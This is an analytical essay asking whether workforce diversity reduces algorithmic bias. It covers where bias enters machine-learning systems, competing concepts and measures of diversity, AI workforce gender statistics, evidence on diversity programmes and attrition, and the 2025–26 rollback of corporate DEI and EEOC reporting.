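# Does a more diverse AI workforce build less biased AI?

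## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Algorithmic bias is systematic error or disadvantage that a computer system produces for some groups of people. Examples include a face-analysis program that misreads dark-skinned women far more often than light-skinned men, and a hiring tool that marks down applicants from women's colleges. Workforce diversity means differences in gender, race, sexuality, class, disability and similar traits among the people who build AI, including those who label its data and test it. Since the late 2010s, companies, researchers and public bodies have claimed that a more diverse workforce will build less biased AI.

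The claim that a more diverse workforce builds less biased AI is about cause and effect. It is separate from the argument that people the field has shut out deserve a fair chance at its jobs, which would hold even if hiring them changed no AI system. Testing the causal claim requires stating it more precisely than its supporters usually do, starting with how much they are claiming.

### A weak claim and a strong one

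In its weak form, the claim is that diversity can help under some conditions. Kuhlman, Jackson and Chunara (2020), in *No computation without representation*, discuss a commercial algorithm that selected American patients for extra medical care. The algorithm used each patient's predicted cost as a measure of how ill the patient was. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white ones. The researchers speculate that a diverse team "may have identified this issue" before the score went into use. They add that the study which exposed the problem did not discuss this possibility.

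The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) makes the strong form of the claim, that a diverse team removes bias. It is a handbook of reusable practices from Data61, the data-science arm of Australia's national research agency CSIRO, and draws on 205 academic and 69 non-academic sources. Its entry "Diverse team" states that building a diverse project team "can effectively eliminate bias", but lists as a drawback that people with different backgrounds may find it harder to communicate. Its examples of the practice in use are Google's 2022 diversity report and similar programmes at Microsoft and Meta. These examples all concern the makeup and culture of a company's staff, and none includes a measurement of a system's bias before and after the team changed.

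A single diverse team that released a biased product would refute the strong form of the claim, at least if "eliminate" has its usual meaning. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because "may" is consistent with any number of disappointing results. It becomes testable only when someone specifies which people do which work and what power they have to change it.

Writers often switch between calling a lack of diversity among developers a contributing factor in AI bias and calling it a root cause. In *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence in digital health for Indigenous populations*, a review of 18 publications, Khan, Bear and colleagues (2026) write that this lack of diversity "can contribute" to biased assumptions and unfair design. A few sentences later, in the same paragraph, they report that the literature has identified it as "a root cause of algorithmic bias". The second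 claim is much stronger, because it implies that removing the cause would remove much of the bias, whereas removing one of several contributing factors may leave most of it in place.

### How the claim developed

An early and influential statement of the claim came from the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University. In *Discriminating Systems*, West, Whittaker and Crawford (2019) reviewed a year's reading on gender, race and power in the AI industry. They observed that people tended to treat discrimination in AI workplaces and by AI products as separate topics, and argued that these are "two versions of the same problem". They described a feedback loop between discriminatory workplaces and discriminatory tools.

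Their clearest example is Amazon's experimental tool for ranking job applicants, which Reuters reported on in 2018. The tool learned from the company's earlier hiring and began to downgrade CVs that contained the word "women's" or named an all-women's college. Engineers changed it to treat those terms neutrally, but they could not be sure that it would treat women fairly, and Amazon eventually abandoned it. Hiring that favoured men had produced records that favoured men, the tool learned from those records, and its rankings would have influenced the next round of hiring. But the workforce affected the software through the hiring records, so an all-female team of engineers would have started with the same problem, though they might have spotted it sooner.

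*Discriminating Systems* argues that problems in the AI workplace and bias in AI systems should be considered together, but it makes separate recommendations for each. Eight cover workplace matters: pay, hiring, promotion and harassment. Four address bias in systems, calling for openness about where AI is used, testing throughout a system's life, a wider range of academic disciplines, and asking whether a system should exist at all. None of these four mentions the gender or race of the staff, so even this report does not say which change in the workplace would produce which change in a product.

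Kuhlman and colleagues got closer to that the following year. They connected the narrow makeup of computing to specific faults: unrepresentative datasets, badly chosen objectives, and missing records of which group people belong to. They also counted 57 experiments on methods for measuring or reducing bias in papers from two 2019 conferences on fairness and AI ethics. Race or gender was the trait at issue in 44 of them, while the field doing the research was mostly male and had few Black or Latino members. But for each fault, they take a known failure and propose that a more diverse group would have anticipated it. At one point they drop the cautious "may have" and write that greater diversity "would have been integral in avoiding" such failures. Hindsight of this kind is useful for finding hypotheses but cannot confirm them, because nobody checked whether comparable systems from more diverse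 teams were any better.

The idea then became general advice. An article from the World Economic Forum (2021) called diverse teams "one of the more effective ways to address bias in AI". Testing that claim would require evidence comparing diverse teams with other remedies, such as better data or outside audits. UN Women (2025), the United Nations agency for gender equality, published an interview recommending that the teams that create AI systems be made up of people of different genders and races. In 2026 the agency argued, according to Open Magazine's *AI Isn't Neutral*, that a diverse team has a better chance of catching bias at the design stage. This version is easier to test than most because it names an action (catching) and a time (design), so a researcher could count how often it happens. A page from UN Geneva (2026) makes a vaguer claim, that whether AI's benefits arrive depends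 on "who is involved in shaping the systems".

The most careful recent restatement, Bano and Zowghi (2026), shares an author with the catalogue that referred to eliminating bias. Bano and Zowghi describe bias as the result of a chain of human decisions about which data to collect, how to label them, what safeguards to add and how to respond to complaints. They want companies to examine those decisions and ask who was missing when people made them. Diverse staffing is now one of several concerns, along with social-science training for engineers, participation by affected groups, tests of how errors fall across groups, and a named person who is accountable for the system once it is running. They also report that nearly half of the AI incidents they reviewed by hand involved a diversity or inclusion issue, most prominently discrimination by race, gender and age. This finding is evidence about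 who is harmed, but it doesn't show whether differently composed teams would have harmed fewer people.

### What the calls leave out

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021) make the central criticism of this literature in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*. They accept that diversity can improve what a group produces, and they think it is worth having on ethical and political grounds regardless. But they argue that calls for a more diverse AI workforce rarely name a pathway, the chain of steps by which changing who is on a team would change the system it builds. They consider this vagueness harmful.

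It encourages what they call "performative diversity initiatives that have no tangible impact on the technology built". A diversity initiative is any programme meant to change who is hired, who stays or who has influence. Suppose a company pays for coding lessons for schoolgirls, as several large technology firms do. If the theory is simply that diversity reduces bias, the lessons count as work on bias. But asking which system they will change, and through whose decisions, shows that any effect is years away and depends on who gets hired, into which job, and whether colleagues listen. The lessons may still be worth paying for, but a company that cites them in response to a biased product has not addressed the bias in that product.

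The vagueness also leads people to misread research. Suppose engineers work alone on a task after someone else has made the main choices, and their identity makes no difference to the result. A reader with only the general claim in mind will conclude that diversity does not work. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga reply that such a result concerns only one narrow way diversity could reduce bias, and is not evidence about what happens when people discuss a design together. Likewise, a laboratory finding that mixed groups solve puzzles better does not transfer to a programmer choosing settings alone.

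Stinson and Vlaad (2024) write in *A feeling for the algorithm* that people often announce diversity as a solution to AI's ethical problems, but how it would work is "seldom spelled out". Their example is a Twitter argument about a 2017 video in which an automatic soap dispenser responds to a white man's hand, ignores a Black man's, and then responds to a white paper towel. The caption presents the video as proof that diversity in technology matters. Some people replied that a company with dark-skinned employees would have found the fault before the product went on sale. Others answered that anyone who knew to test on a range of skin tones could have found it. These are rival proposals, one about hiring and one about testing, and the video isn't evidence for one over the other.

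Fazelpour and De-Arteaga distinguish two main pathways. In the cognitive pathway, people with different backgrounds bring different knowledge, skills or concerns to a task. In the information elaboration pathway, a mixed group shares, questions and combines information better than a uniform one, even if its members know the same things.

Two more terms come from the social sciences. A mediator is an intermediate step through which an effect occurs, such as an engineer seeing a problem and raising an objection. A moderator is a condition that strengthens, weakens or reverses the effect, such as how much freedom the task allows. The distinction matters when a study finds no effect, because the remedy depends on which one was responsible. Nobody may have objected, so the mediator was missing, or people may have objected freely but had no room to act because of the specification, which would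 be a moderator.

### Where bias enters a system

If workforce diversity affects bias in AI, it must do so at some stage of building the system. Most of the systems at issue use machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past examples and applies them to new cases. The stages are roughly problem formulation, data and labels, the model, testing, and deployment, although teams often go back and repeat a stage.

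*Fairness in Machine Learning*, from the makers of Fairlearn, a software toolkit for assessing such systems, says that unfair behaviour has many causes. Society's prejudices may affect the data or developers' decisions, or the data may include too few examples of some group. Because these causes overlap and make each other worse, Fairlearn defines unfairness by the harm to people, whatever the cause. The definition is sensible, but it creates a problem for the claim about diversity. A measured gap between groups shows that something went wrong, but not at which stage, so it can't show whose presence could have prevented it.

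Problem formulation covers the decisions about what a system is for, what it predicts and what counts as success. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga compare two uses of almost the same prediction, the chance that a borrower will fail to repay. One scheme used it to offer students early academic support. Another used it to time public messages on borrowers' social networks that would shame them into paying. Inspecting the prediction alone would not reveal this difference. In the health case, bias entered at this stage because spending was used as a stand-in for health needs. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them at a given level of illness. Even a model that predicted spending perfectly would therefore have understated their needs.

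The data and the labels come next. Labels are the answers attached to each example ("this is a face", "this comment is hateful"). Some groups may hardly appear in the data. West and colleagues cite an estimate that only 7 per cent of the images in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a widely used collection of face photographs, show Black people. The collectors took the pictures from news media of the early 2000s, when white men dominated the coverage. Labels reflect the judgement of whoever supplied them. A person who does not know a dialect may mark an ordinary remark as abuse, and software that learns from that label will repeat the mistake. Data can also accurately record something unjust, as Amazon's hiring files did.

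At the model stage, engineers choose what the software should optimise and which facts about a person it may use. They often choose to make the average error as small as possible. Suppose 90 per cent of the examples come from one group and 10 per cent from another. A model that is wrong 5 per cent of the time for the large group and 25 per cent of the time for the small one has an average error of 7 per cent (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 25). A model that is wrong 8 per cent of the time for both groups has a higher average error. An engineer who compares only averages will therefore pick the first model, even without ill will or a mistake in the arithmetic.

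Testing can reveal these problems if it covers the right cases. Computer scientists commonly try a program on themselves first. Stinson and Vlaad checked the three most cited papers on face recognition and found the researchers' own faces among the test images in every one. If the researchers look alike, the faces in the test set will too. Testing one trait at a time can also miss bias. Bano and Zowghi note that a system can appear fair by gender and fair by race but still fail people at the overlap, such as dark-skinned women.

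Testers also have to decide what to measure. One popular measure, statistical parity, takes the share of each group that receives a favourable prediction and subtracts one from the other:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)|

Here Ŷ = 1 means that the system predicts the good outcome, and A records which group a person belongs to. A value of zero means that equal shares of each group get that prediction. Kuhlman and colleagues warn that the figure can be zero while a deep inequality persists. For example, it is zero if 30 per cent of each group gets a treatment that one group needs twice as often. Other measures exist, but some of them cannot all be satisfied together. "Less biased" therefore has no fixed meaning until somebody picks a measure, and a diverse team may well disagree about which to pick.

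Deployment can introduce bias that no earlier test would catch. Uber used face recognition as a security check on its drivers. The check failed for some people in the middle of a gender transition, who couldn't work while their accounts were suspended. West and colleagues suggest that another way to verify accounts might be a better repair than a more accurate face scanner. They also point to police surveillance, where a system that recognises everyone equally well could do more harm to the communities that police watch most. Bias can also enter through the way people use a system's advice. A study of bail decisions in Kentucky, which Fazelpour and De-Arteaga discuss, found that judges overrode the software's recommendation in favour of harsher terms more often in counties with larger Black populations.

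Different people usually control these stages, and they often work for different organisations. American state governments tend to buy tools for predicting reoffending from outside firms, but decide for themselves what to predict and how courts will use the predictions. Even a successful diversity programme at the supplier would not change who makes those decisions. A programme that changed only who labels data could change the labels but not the objective.

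### What makes a team diverse

The term "more diverse" is just as vague. Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications*, ask whether the crowd at Vancouver's 2017 Vaisakhi parade, a Sikh festival, was religiously diverse. One could say no, because nearly everyone belonged to a single faith. One could say yes, because most of the crowd, unlike most Canadians, were not Christian. One could also say yes because the main branches of North American Sikhism attended in proportion to their size. All three answers are consistent with the facts but rely on different concepts of diversity. A concept is distinct from a measure, which is a formula for quantifying it.

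Egalitarian diversity is an even spread of people across categories. Representative diversity is a match between a team and a chosen reference population. Normic diversity is distance from the group that has dominated the field. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga illustrate these differences with a population of four ethnic groups in the shares {0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2}. The first group has historically held most of the power, and the fourth has suffered exclusion. Team A has the shares {0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0}, and team B has {0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6}. If each team has ten members, A has six people from the dominant group and none from the fourth, while B has none from the dominant group and six from the fourth.

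The most common measure of egalitarian diversity is Blau's index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each category. It equals the chance that two people drawn at random from the team, with the first put back before the second draw, belong to different categories. For team A this is 1 − (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0) = 0.56. Team B also scores 0.56, because it has the same shares in a different order and the index doesn't depend on which group has which share.

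To measure representative diversity, one can add up the absolute differences between each group's share of the team and its share of the population, then halve the total. The result is the fraction of members one would have to replace to match the population exactly, so a lower figure means a more representative team. Team A differs by 0.2 in the first group and 0.2 in the fourth, which gives 0.2, or two people in ten. Team B differs by 0.4 in each, which gives 0.4, or four people in ten, so Team A is more representative.

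A simple measure of normic diversity is the share of the team from outside the dominant group. The share is 0.4 for A and 1.0 for B, so B is far more diverse by this measure. The table adds two more teams for comparison.

| Group | Shares | Blau's index | Distance from population | Share outside dominant group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | {0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2} | 0.72 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Evenly spread team | {0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25} | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
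| Team A | {0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0} | 0.56 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Team B | {0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6} | 0.56 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Team drawn only from the fourth group | {0, 0, 0, 1} | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The team in the bottom row has the maximum normic diversity but no egalitarian diversity. Stinson and Vlaad give the example of a workforce made up entirely of Asian women. They know of no initiative that aims to exclude a dominant group, and they suggest treating normic diversity as a temporary correction rather than a final goal.

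The 2021 preprint by Fazelpour and De-Arteaga suggests that team B might count as the more diverse of the two teams in the representative sense. For the population they give, it does not, whether the differences are squared or taken as absolute values. This error doesn't affect their larger argument, because the normic concept is meant to capture B's advantage.

Team B could do better than team A against a different reference population. If the system scores defendants for bail, and those defendants fall into the four groups in the shares {0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5}, team A's distance rises to 0.5 and team B's falls to 0.1. The choice of reference population therefore depends on a judgement about whom the team ought to resemble, which cannot be derived from a formula. Steel and colleagues illustrate this with a university engineering department whose gender balance matches that of recent engineering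 PhDs but falls well short of the undergraduates'.

People seldom notice these differences, perhaps because much of the public discussion concerns women. When there are two categories of equal size, an even spread also matches the population. Even so, the target for women depends on the definition used. Stinson and Vlaad show that "too few women in AI" could mean fewer than 50 per cent (an even split), fewer than 52 per cent (the general population), fewer than 37 per cent (the highest share women have ever had among computer science graduates), or fewer than 100 per cent (a literal normic reading). A company with 40 per cent women in its technical jobs could therefore report that it had met its goal or missed it, depending on which definition it chose.

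The choice of concept also depends on how diversity is expected to help. If a wider range of ideas is meant to turn up more alternatives, an even spread is the natural choice. A representative team makes sense where democratic legitimacy matters, as in a citizens' panel on whether a court should adopt a risk score. It can also make sense when a group is weighing expert opinion on a question where the evidence is strong, since equal places for every view would give fringe positions more weight than the evidence supports.

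Normic diversity fits best with the idea of a standpoint, which in feminist philosophy means an understanding of how institutions treat a group. People gain this understanding by reflecting on experience, not by membership alone. Philosophers in this tradition argue that members of marginalised groups are more likely to develop it, and in some settings see more accurately how an institution works. They treat this as a claim to check case by case. A normic measure, however, counts only membership. Team B scores 1.0 because all ten people come from outside the dominant group, whether or not any of them has thought about bail, policing or how a risk score might go wrong.

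Confusing the concepts can lead to an unsupported conclusion even when the data are sound. Steel and colleagues discuss a review of workplace research by the management scholars Aparna Joshi and Hyuntak Roh, which reported that greater gender diversity was more likely to cause friction in mostly male settings than in balanced ones, and that greater ethnic diversity was more likely to do so in mostly white ones. Joshi and Roh, who understood diversity as an even spread, concluded that its bad effects are weaker where a group is already balanced. If that is right, a few men joining an overwhelmingly female team should cause the same friction as a few women joining a male one. The studies could not show this because the uniform groups in them were also run by a socially dominant majority, so the friction may have come from uniformity or from dominance. The difference matters to an AI company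 because any change in the mix should help if the cause is uniformity, but if it is dominance, the company could even out its numbers and still leave the same people deciding whose objections count.

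## Who works in AI and what diversity programmes change

A diversity initiative has to change the team that builds an AI system before it can change the system. Checking whether the team has changed requires counting the people who build AI. The newest counts come from LinkedIn and cover gender.

### Who holds the jobs

LinkedIn examined about 15,000 companies in 27 countries and found that women held 27 per cent of AI roles at AI companies and 31 per cent at other companies, the trade magazine Carrier Management (2026) reported in September. Women with a background in AI held 13 per cent of executive posts in the AI industry, compared with about 19 per cent in other sectors. Promotion alone can't explain the low share of women executives, because women hold only 29 per cent of entry-level AI jobs at AI companies, according to the news outlet The Persistent.

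Women made up 26 per cent of people hired into US jobs that require AI skills and 50 per cent of those hired into other jobs, according to an August 2026 LinkedIn analysis reported in CBS News' *Women are being left behind in high-paying AI jobs boom* (2026). The typical AI listing offered about $177,000, compared with about $80,000 for the typical listing outside AI.

Job titles give a rough idea of who has influence. AI laboratories call many of their researchers and engineers "members of technical staff". Men took 82 per cent of new jobs with that title in 2025, according to Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026), and the median listed pay in 2026 was $223,000. Data annotators, who label the data, are about half women, and their median pay is $51,000. Fortune (2026) gives LinkedIn's shares for two senior titles, head of AI and director of AI.

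| Jobs counted | Women's share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| New US hires into jobs outside AI | 50% | CBS News |
| New US hires into AI jobs | 26% | CBS News |
| AI roles at companies outside the AI industry, 27 countries | 31% | Carrier Management |
| AI roles at AI companies, 27 countries | 27% | Carrier Management |
| Executive posts at AI companies (women with AI backgrounds) | 13% | Carrier Management |
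| Director of AI | 26% | Fortune |
| Head of AI | 20% | Fortune |
| New hires as member of technical staff, 2025 | 18% | Axios |
| Data annotator | about 50% | Axios |

The rows are not all comparable. Some cover new hires and others cover everyone in the job, and news reports sometimes mix the two. Axios gives the 18 per cent as a share of new hires, while Fortune gives it as a share of the jobs. Company-wide totals also may not show which jobs women hold. A company with 100 technical staff, 18 of them women, and 100 annotators, 50 of them women, could report a workforce that is 34 per cent female. It could raise that figure by hiring more women as annotators, without changing who decides what its systems are for.

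LinkedIn's figures also cover only people with profiles, so they probably miss many contract workers who label data for a few dollars an hour. They include few Chinese developers, because LinkedIn closed its last service in mainland China in 2023. Pooling 27 countries hides the differences between them. Counting women and men doesn't measure race, class, disability or sexuality, which the claim about bias also covers.

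For race, the available figures are older and mostly cover whole companies, including their lawyers and sales staff. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that fewer than 5 per cent of employees at Microsoft, Google and Facebook were Black between 2018 and 2020. Amazon's corporate workforce in 2020 was 7.2 per cent Black, 7.5 per cent Latino and 0.5 per cent Native American. The 2019 figures that West and colleagues popularised, which put women at 15 per cent of AI research staff at Facebook and 10 per cent at Google, are also out of date. Differences between these older figures and the 2026 ones can't be read as a trend, because the job definitions differ.

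*Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (Shorenstein Center, October 2026) surveyed more than 5,000 American adults and analysed over 78,000 news articles. Headlines about AI named men 14.6 times as often as women, and respondents of every gender thought that AI development reflects men's needs better than women's. These findings are evidence about media visibility and public belief, and don't show who works on the teams that design AI systems.

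Bowman (2026), in *Are women missing out on tech jobs?*, argues that education and career preferences explain much of the shortage of women in technology. Women earn 21 per cent of American computer science degrees, and 27 per cent of young women would consider a career in technology, against 62 per cent of young men. Bowman accepts that there is some discrimination but thinks other factors matter a lot. The argument is persuasive on hiring if computer science graduates are the relevant pool, because women's 26 per cent share of new hires is slightly above their share of those graduates. It does less to explain why women hold a smaller share of AI roles at AI companies than at other companies, since both recruit from the same graduates. Nor does it fully explain why women's share at AI companies halves between AI roles overall and executive roles. The mix of jobs may account for some of these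 differences. The preferences also need explaining, since many young women report that nobody has ever mentioned a technology career to them.

### What each kind of programme changes

Diversity programmes act at different points. Recruitment programmes widen the pool of applicants. Training tries to change how managers and colleagues behave. Mentoring helps existing employees advance. Affinity groups, which companies often call employee resource groups, give members companionship and support. Targets give a company a number to reach, and published reports let outsiders see whether it has done so.

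The best evidence on which diversity programmes change a workforce comes from American employers in general, not from AI companies. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) matched the workforce reports that employers file each year with the federal government to a survey of which programmes each employer had adopted, and when. The study followed 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 and measured the share of managers who were white women, Black women or Black men.

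The broadest gains came from programmes that made someone responsible for results, such as affirmative action plans, diversity committees and dedicated diversity staff. Mentoring and networking programmes had modest effects. Diversity training, and appraisals that graded managers on diversity, had the least effect. But training, mentoring and networking all worked better in workplaces that had also made someone responsible for results.

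*Why Diversity Programs Fail* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2016) used data from 829 firms to estimate how diversity programmes changed the make-up of management. Five years after a firm began college recruitment aimed at women, the share of women in its management had risen by about 10 per cent on average. This is a relative change, so a firm where 20 per cent of managers were women would reach 22 per cent. Mentoring raised the shares of several minority groups in management by between 9 and 24 per cent, and diversity task forces had similar or larger effects. Where firms made diversity training compulsory for managers, the share of Black women in management fell by 9 per cent and the shares of Asian American men and women fell by 4 to 5 per cent. Dobbin and Kalev argue that managers resent compulsion, whereas recruiting or mentoring someone gives them a stake in that person's success.

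None of this evidence comes from an experiment. Firms chose their programmes, and a new chief executive who sets up a task force may also start promoting women for other reasons. Following the same workplace over time controls for constant differences between firms, but not for a change in attitudes that coincides with the programme. The outcome measured was also the makeup of management across the economy, and having more women as branch managers at a bank is quite different from having more women choose training objectives at an AI laboratory.

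*The mixed effects of online diversity training* (Chang, Milkman and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 3,016 employees of a global company. They were randomly given either a short online course about bias or a placebo course on another subject, and the researchers tracked their decisions at work for up to 20 weeks. Among groups that had been less supportive of women at the start, the bias course changed attitudes but not behaviour. Some behaviour did change among groups that were already strongly supportive. This fits the weak results for training in the workplace studies, though one course at one company can't settle what longer programmes do.

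Targets are harder to judge because they range from a private aspiration to a legal quota. Norway went furthest by requiring the boards of its public limited companies to have at least 40 per cent of each sex. Bertrand, Black and colleagues (2019), in *Breaking the Glass Ceiling?*, found that the law brought well-qualified women onto boards but had no clear benefit for the much larger number of women in lower positions at the same companies. A company can therefore meet a target without changing who builds its products.

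The case for published reports is weaker. Publishing diversity figures can affect hiring only through embarrassment, competition or enforcement. *Rage against the Iron Cage* (Dobbin, Schrage and Kalev, 2015), a study of 816 American workplaces over 30 years, offers indirect support. It found that formal personnel reforms did more for diversity when diversity managers or federal regulators were monitoring them. This supports monitoring by people with power, which publishing an annual report may or may not bring about.

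### Why people leave

Hiring more people from an underrepresented group may not raise the group's share of the workforce if its members leave at a higher rate than others. Suppose a team of 100 has 20 women and replaces everyone who leaves, and 30 per cent of its new hires are women. If one woman in five leaves each year but only one man in ten, the team loses 4 women and 8 men and hires 12 people, of whom 3.6 on average are women. It ends the year with slightly fewer women. If these rates continue, women's share of the team settles at about 18 per cent. If women left at the same rate as men, their share would climb towards 30 per cent with no change in hiring.

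Researchers at Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, studied the causes of this kind of loss for *After the Offer*. They interviewed AI workers in several countries who belonged to minorities by race, gender, sexuality, disability or immigration status, as well as managers and people who run diversity programmes. Workers said they had left, or meant to leave, because the organisation did not support their careers or because its values did not match their own. Many had joined the field to do some good and found that their employer gave this low priority. Workers also described prejudice, stereotyping and being the token member of a group.

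Almost all participants had attended diversity training. They rated courses about a particular group more highly than general ones, but even the better courses had little to do with what their teams were building. Everyone who mentioned affinity groups praised them, chiefly for mentoring and friendship, but the groups also took up a lot of members' time, which employers seldom rewarded. Partnership on AI warns that supporting such groups "will not necessarily make an organization's AI or tech more inclusive", so it treats them as a way to retain staff rather than to fix products.

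Interviews like these can show how someone comes to resign, but not how common each reason is, or whether white men leave for similar reasons, since the study did not set out to sample them. Partnership on AI's *Retaining Diverse AI Talent* cites a 2017 survey of people who had left American technology jobs, in which 37 per cent named unfairness as their main reason. That survey covered the whole technology industry, some years before the present boom in AI.

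Abdulsalam and colleagues surveyed AI workers from November 2023 to March 2024. They advertised the survey at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, and through affinity groups such as Women in Machine Learning and Black in AI. Of the 1,260 people who took part, 796 finished. Slightly more than half worked in universities. About 61 per cent were women, though the researchers put women's share of the field at about 22 per cent.

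Most respondents were fairly content, and 66 per cent had never thought of leaving their employer for reasons to do with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Another 19 per cent, or 152 people, had thought of it at least several times a year. Women and people of other minority genders made up 77 per cent of those 152 and 70 per cent of the whole sample, a difference that falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058). The 92 respondents with a disability or chronic condition did think about leaving significantly more often than the rest, and of those who answered a question about adjustments, 41 per cent were not confident that they could ask for them without harming their careers.

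These results are a poor guide to how many people will leave, because people who think about leaving may stay, and the recruitment method drew in people who already cared about the subject. The question is also ambiguous, because people who think their employer does too little about diversity and people who think it does too much could both answer "several times a year". The comparisons within the sample are more useful, and the one for disability deserves more attention than it gets in a debate that is mostly about women and race. Respondents also agreed more readily that their employer claimed to value diversity than that it showed any visible commitment to it.

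### The retreat of 2025 and 2026

Large AI developers began cutting their diversity programmes around the time Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. On 10 January Meta told its staff that it was ending its equity and inclusion training, its rule that managers consider a diverse slate of candidates, and its diversity team. It had already dropped its goals for the representation of women and minorities, saying they could give the impression that it made decisions based on race or gender, which it denied doing. On 5 February Google told employees that it would no longer set hiring targets for under-represented groups, and said that as a federal contractor it was reviewing its programmes in light of new government rules. That month OpenAI replaced a web page about its commitment to diversity with one about "dynamic teams". By the end of 2025 Google, Meta and Microsoft had stopped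 publishing their yearly diversity reports.

The new rules began with an executive order that Trump signed on 21 January 2025. It revoked a 1965 order that had required federal contractors to practise affirmative action, and it told agencies to make contractors certify that they ran no unlawful diversity programmes. In March the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces American law against workplace discrimination, warned that employers could break the law by reserving mentoring or membership of an affinity group for people of one race or sex. In June the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that workers from majority groups do not have to meet a higher standard than others to prove discrimination.

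Supporters of these changes also have a legal argument, which holds whether or not diversity is useful. American law forbids employers to hire or promote people because of their race or sex. A target doesn't require managers to do that, but a manager who is two hires short and whose bonus depends on meeting the target has a reason to. Without the target or the bonus, the same programme gives managers much less reason. Defenders reply that employers can meet a target by advertising more widely and removing unfair barriers, and that an employer who never tracks the numbers will not notice those barriers. The workplace studies only partly support the first of these claims. The college recruitment that raised women's share of management was aimed at women, so its success doesn't show that wider advertising would do the same. Mentoring also worked, and employers can offer it to everyone.

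If the findings from other industries carry over to AI, Meta lost little by ending general training and probably lost more by disbanding the team responsible for diversity results. Nobody has yet tested this at AI companies.

### The vote to end workforce reporting

On 21 July 2026 the EEOC voted two to one to end the reports that had made the workplace studies possible. Since 1966, private employers with at least 100 workers have filed the EEO-1 form each year. It records the number of workers in each of ten job categories by sex and by race or ethnicity. Olson (2026), in *Federal civil rights agency EEOC votes to scrap 60-year-old workforce diversity reporting*, reports that the form covers more than 50 million employees and 73,000 employers.

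The agency voted only to propose scrapping the requirement, though headlines said it was already gone. Employers must keep filing until there is a final rule, as the employer association DirectEmployers (2026) told its members. The agency held a hearing on 11 August and took comments until 24 August. It received nearly 3,000, and commenters disagreed sharply about whether the data were useful and constitutional, according to Law360's *EEOC Plan To End Data Surveys Draws About 3K Comments*. At the start of September a final rule could still come at any time, and the employment lawyers Goldstein and Paretti (2026), in *Should Employers Continue to Collect EEO Data?*, advised employers to keep collecting the data. Lawsuits could delay a final rule, and a later administration could reverse it.

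Collection had already slowed. The newest public figures are from 2023. The agency has collected the 2024 figures but not released them, and in July it had not yet opened the website where employers file for 2025, as Cozen O'Connor's *Is This the End?* (2026) noted. California and Illinois require their own reports, and Colorado recently passed a similar law. California's rule matters most here because so many AI companies are based there.

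In its proposal, the EEOC (2026) argues that the reports may encourage discrimination. An employer that has to report its racial makeup to an agency that could sue it may start hiring by race to make the figures look safe. The commission also argues that the government is requiring employers to classify people by race. Under the Constitution, such a classification must be narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose, and the commission thinks that collecting data from every large employer, without an accusation against any of them, fails that test. It would still demand records when investigating a particular complaint. It estimates that the reports cost employers almost $275 million a year, which is at most about $5.50 per covered worker.

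Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, voted against. "Discrimination does not go away just because you erase the data," she said, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. "It just becomes harder to prove." Former Democratic commissioners and civil rights groups object that the agency has used the reports to find patterns that no single worker could see. A woman whom a company turns down for a job, for example, doesn't know whether it also turned down most of the other women who applied.

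The commission claims only that the reports "may encourage" employers to discriminate. A company that wanted safe-looking numbers would have a motive to hire by race, but it could also improve them lawfully by recruiting more widely. Goldstein and Paretti suggest that employers who keep collecting the data should use them only for reporting and for checking their own practices, not for employment decisions. That would address much of the concern about managers' decisions, but not the constitutional objection to classifying people at all. Ending the reports would also remove evidence that white or male workers could use. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the commission, has urged white men to come forward with complaints, and if a company was systematically passing them over, the pattern would appear in the same figures.

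The form was always too coarse to describe the AI workforce well. It has no category for people who build AI, and it groups machine-learning engineers with accountants and lawyers as "professionals". It covers only workers in the United States and omits disability, sexuality and class. Even before the vote, anyone wanting to know whether a programme had changed the team behind a particular system would have needed the company's own records.

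## What people notice because of their experience

The simplest explanation of how changing who is on a team could improve a company's products is that the new people know things their colleagues don't. This explanation, the cognitive pathway, holds only if four things are true: a person's background gave them certain experiences, those experiences taught them something, what they learned is relevant to the task, and nobody else on the team knew it.

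Each of these can fail. Two people of the same race or gender may have lived very differently, so background is only a rough guide to experience. People may also learn little from an experience. For example, someone whose hands don't trigger an automatic tap may decide that the tap is broken. Knowing how sensors respond to dark skin doesn't help someone write billing software, and even relevant knowledge may go unused. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga point out that people have little chance to draw on what makes them different when a task is trivial or laid out as a fixed series of steps. And if colleagues already know about a problem, hiring someone else who knows about it won't fix whatever stopped them from acting.

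Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite some general evidence for the pathway. One review of workplace research found that diverse groups considered more and better alternatives. A study of scientific teams found that teams with both men and women produced higher-quality work, as measured by citations. Neither result is about bias in a product, and scientists cite papers for many reasons besides quality.

### The soap dispenser

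The automatic soap dispenser that failed to detect a Black man's hand is a good example for working through the four steps because its fault is so simple. These dispensers shine light downward and release soap when enough light bounces back. Dark skin reflects less light, so a sensor set for pale hands can miss dark ones. A dark-skinned engineer who tried the prototype would have found the fault at once, without any special insight into racism or sensors.

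Stinson and Vlaad, who noted that developers often test on themselves, see the same pattern in speech software that fails on regional accents and in kitchen counters that are too high for the people who cook at them.

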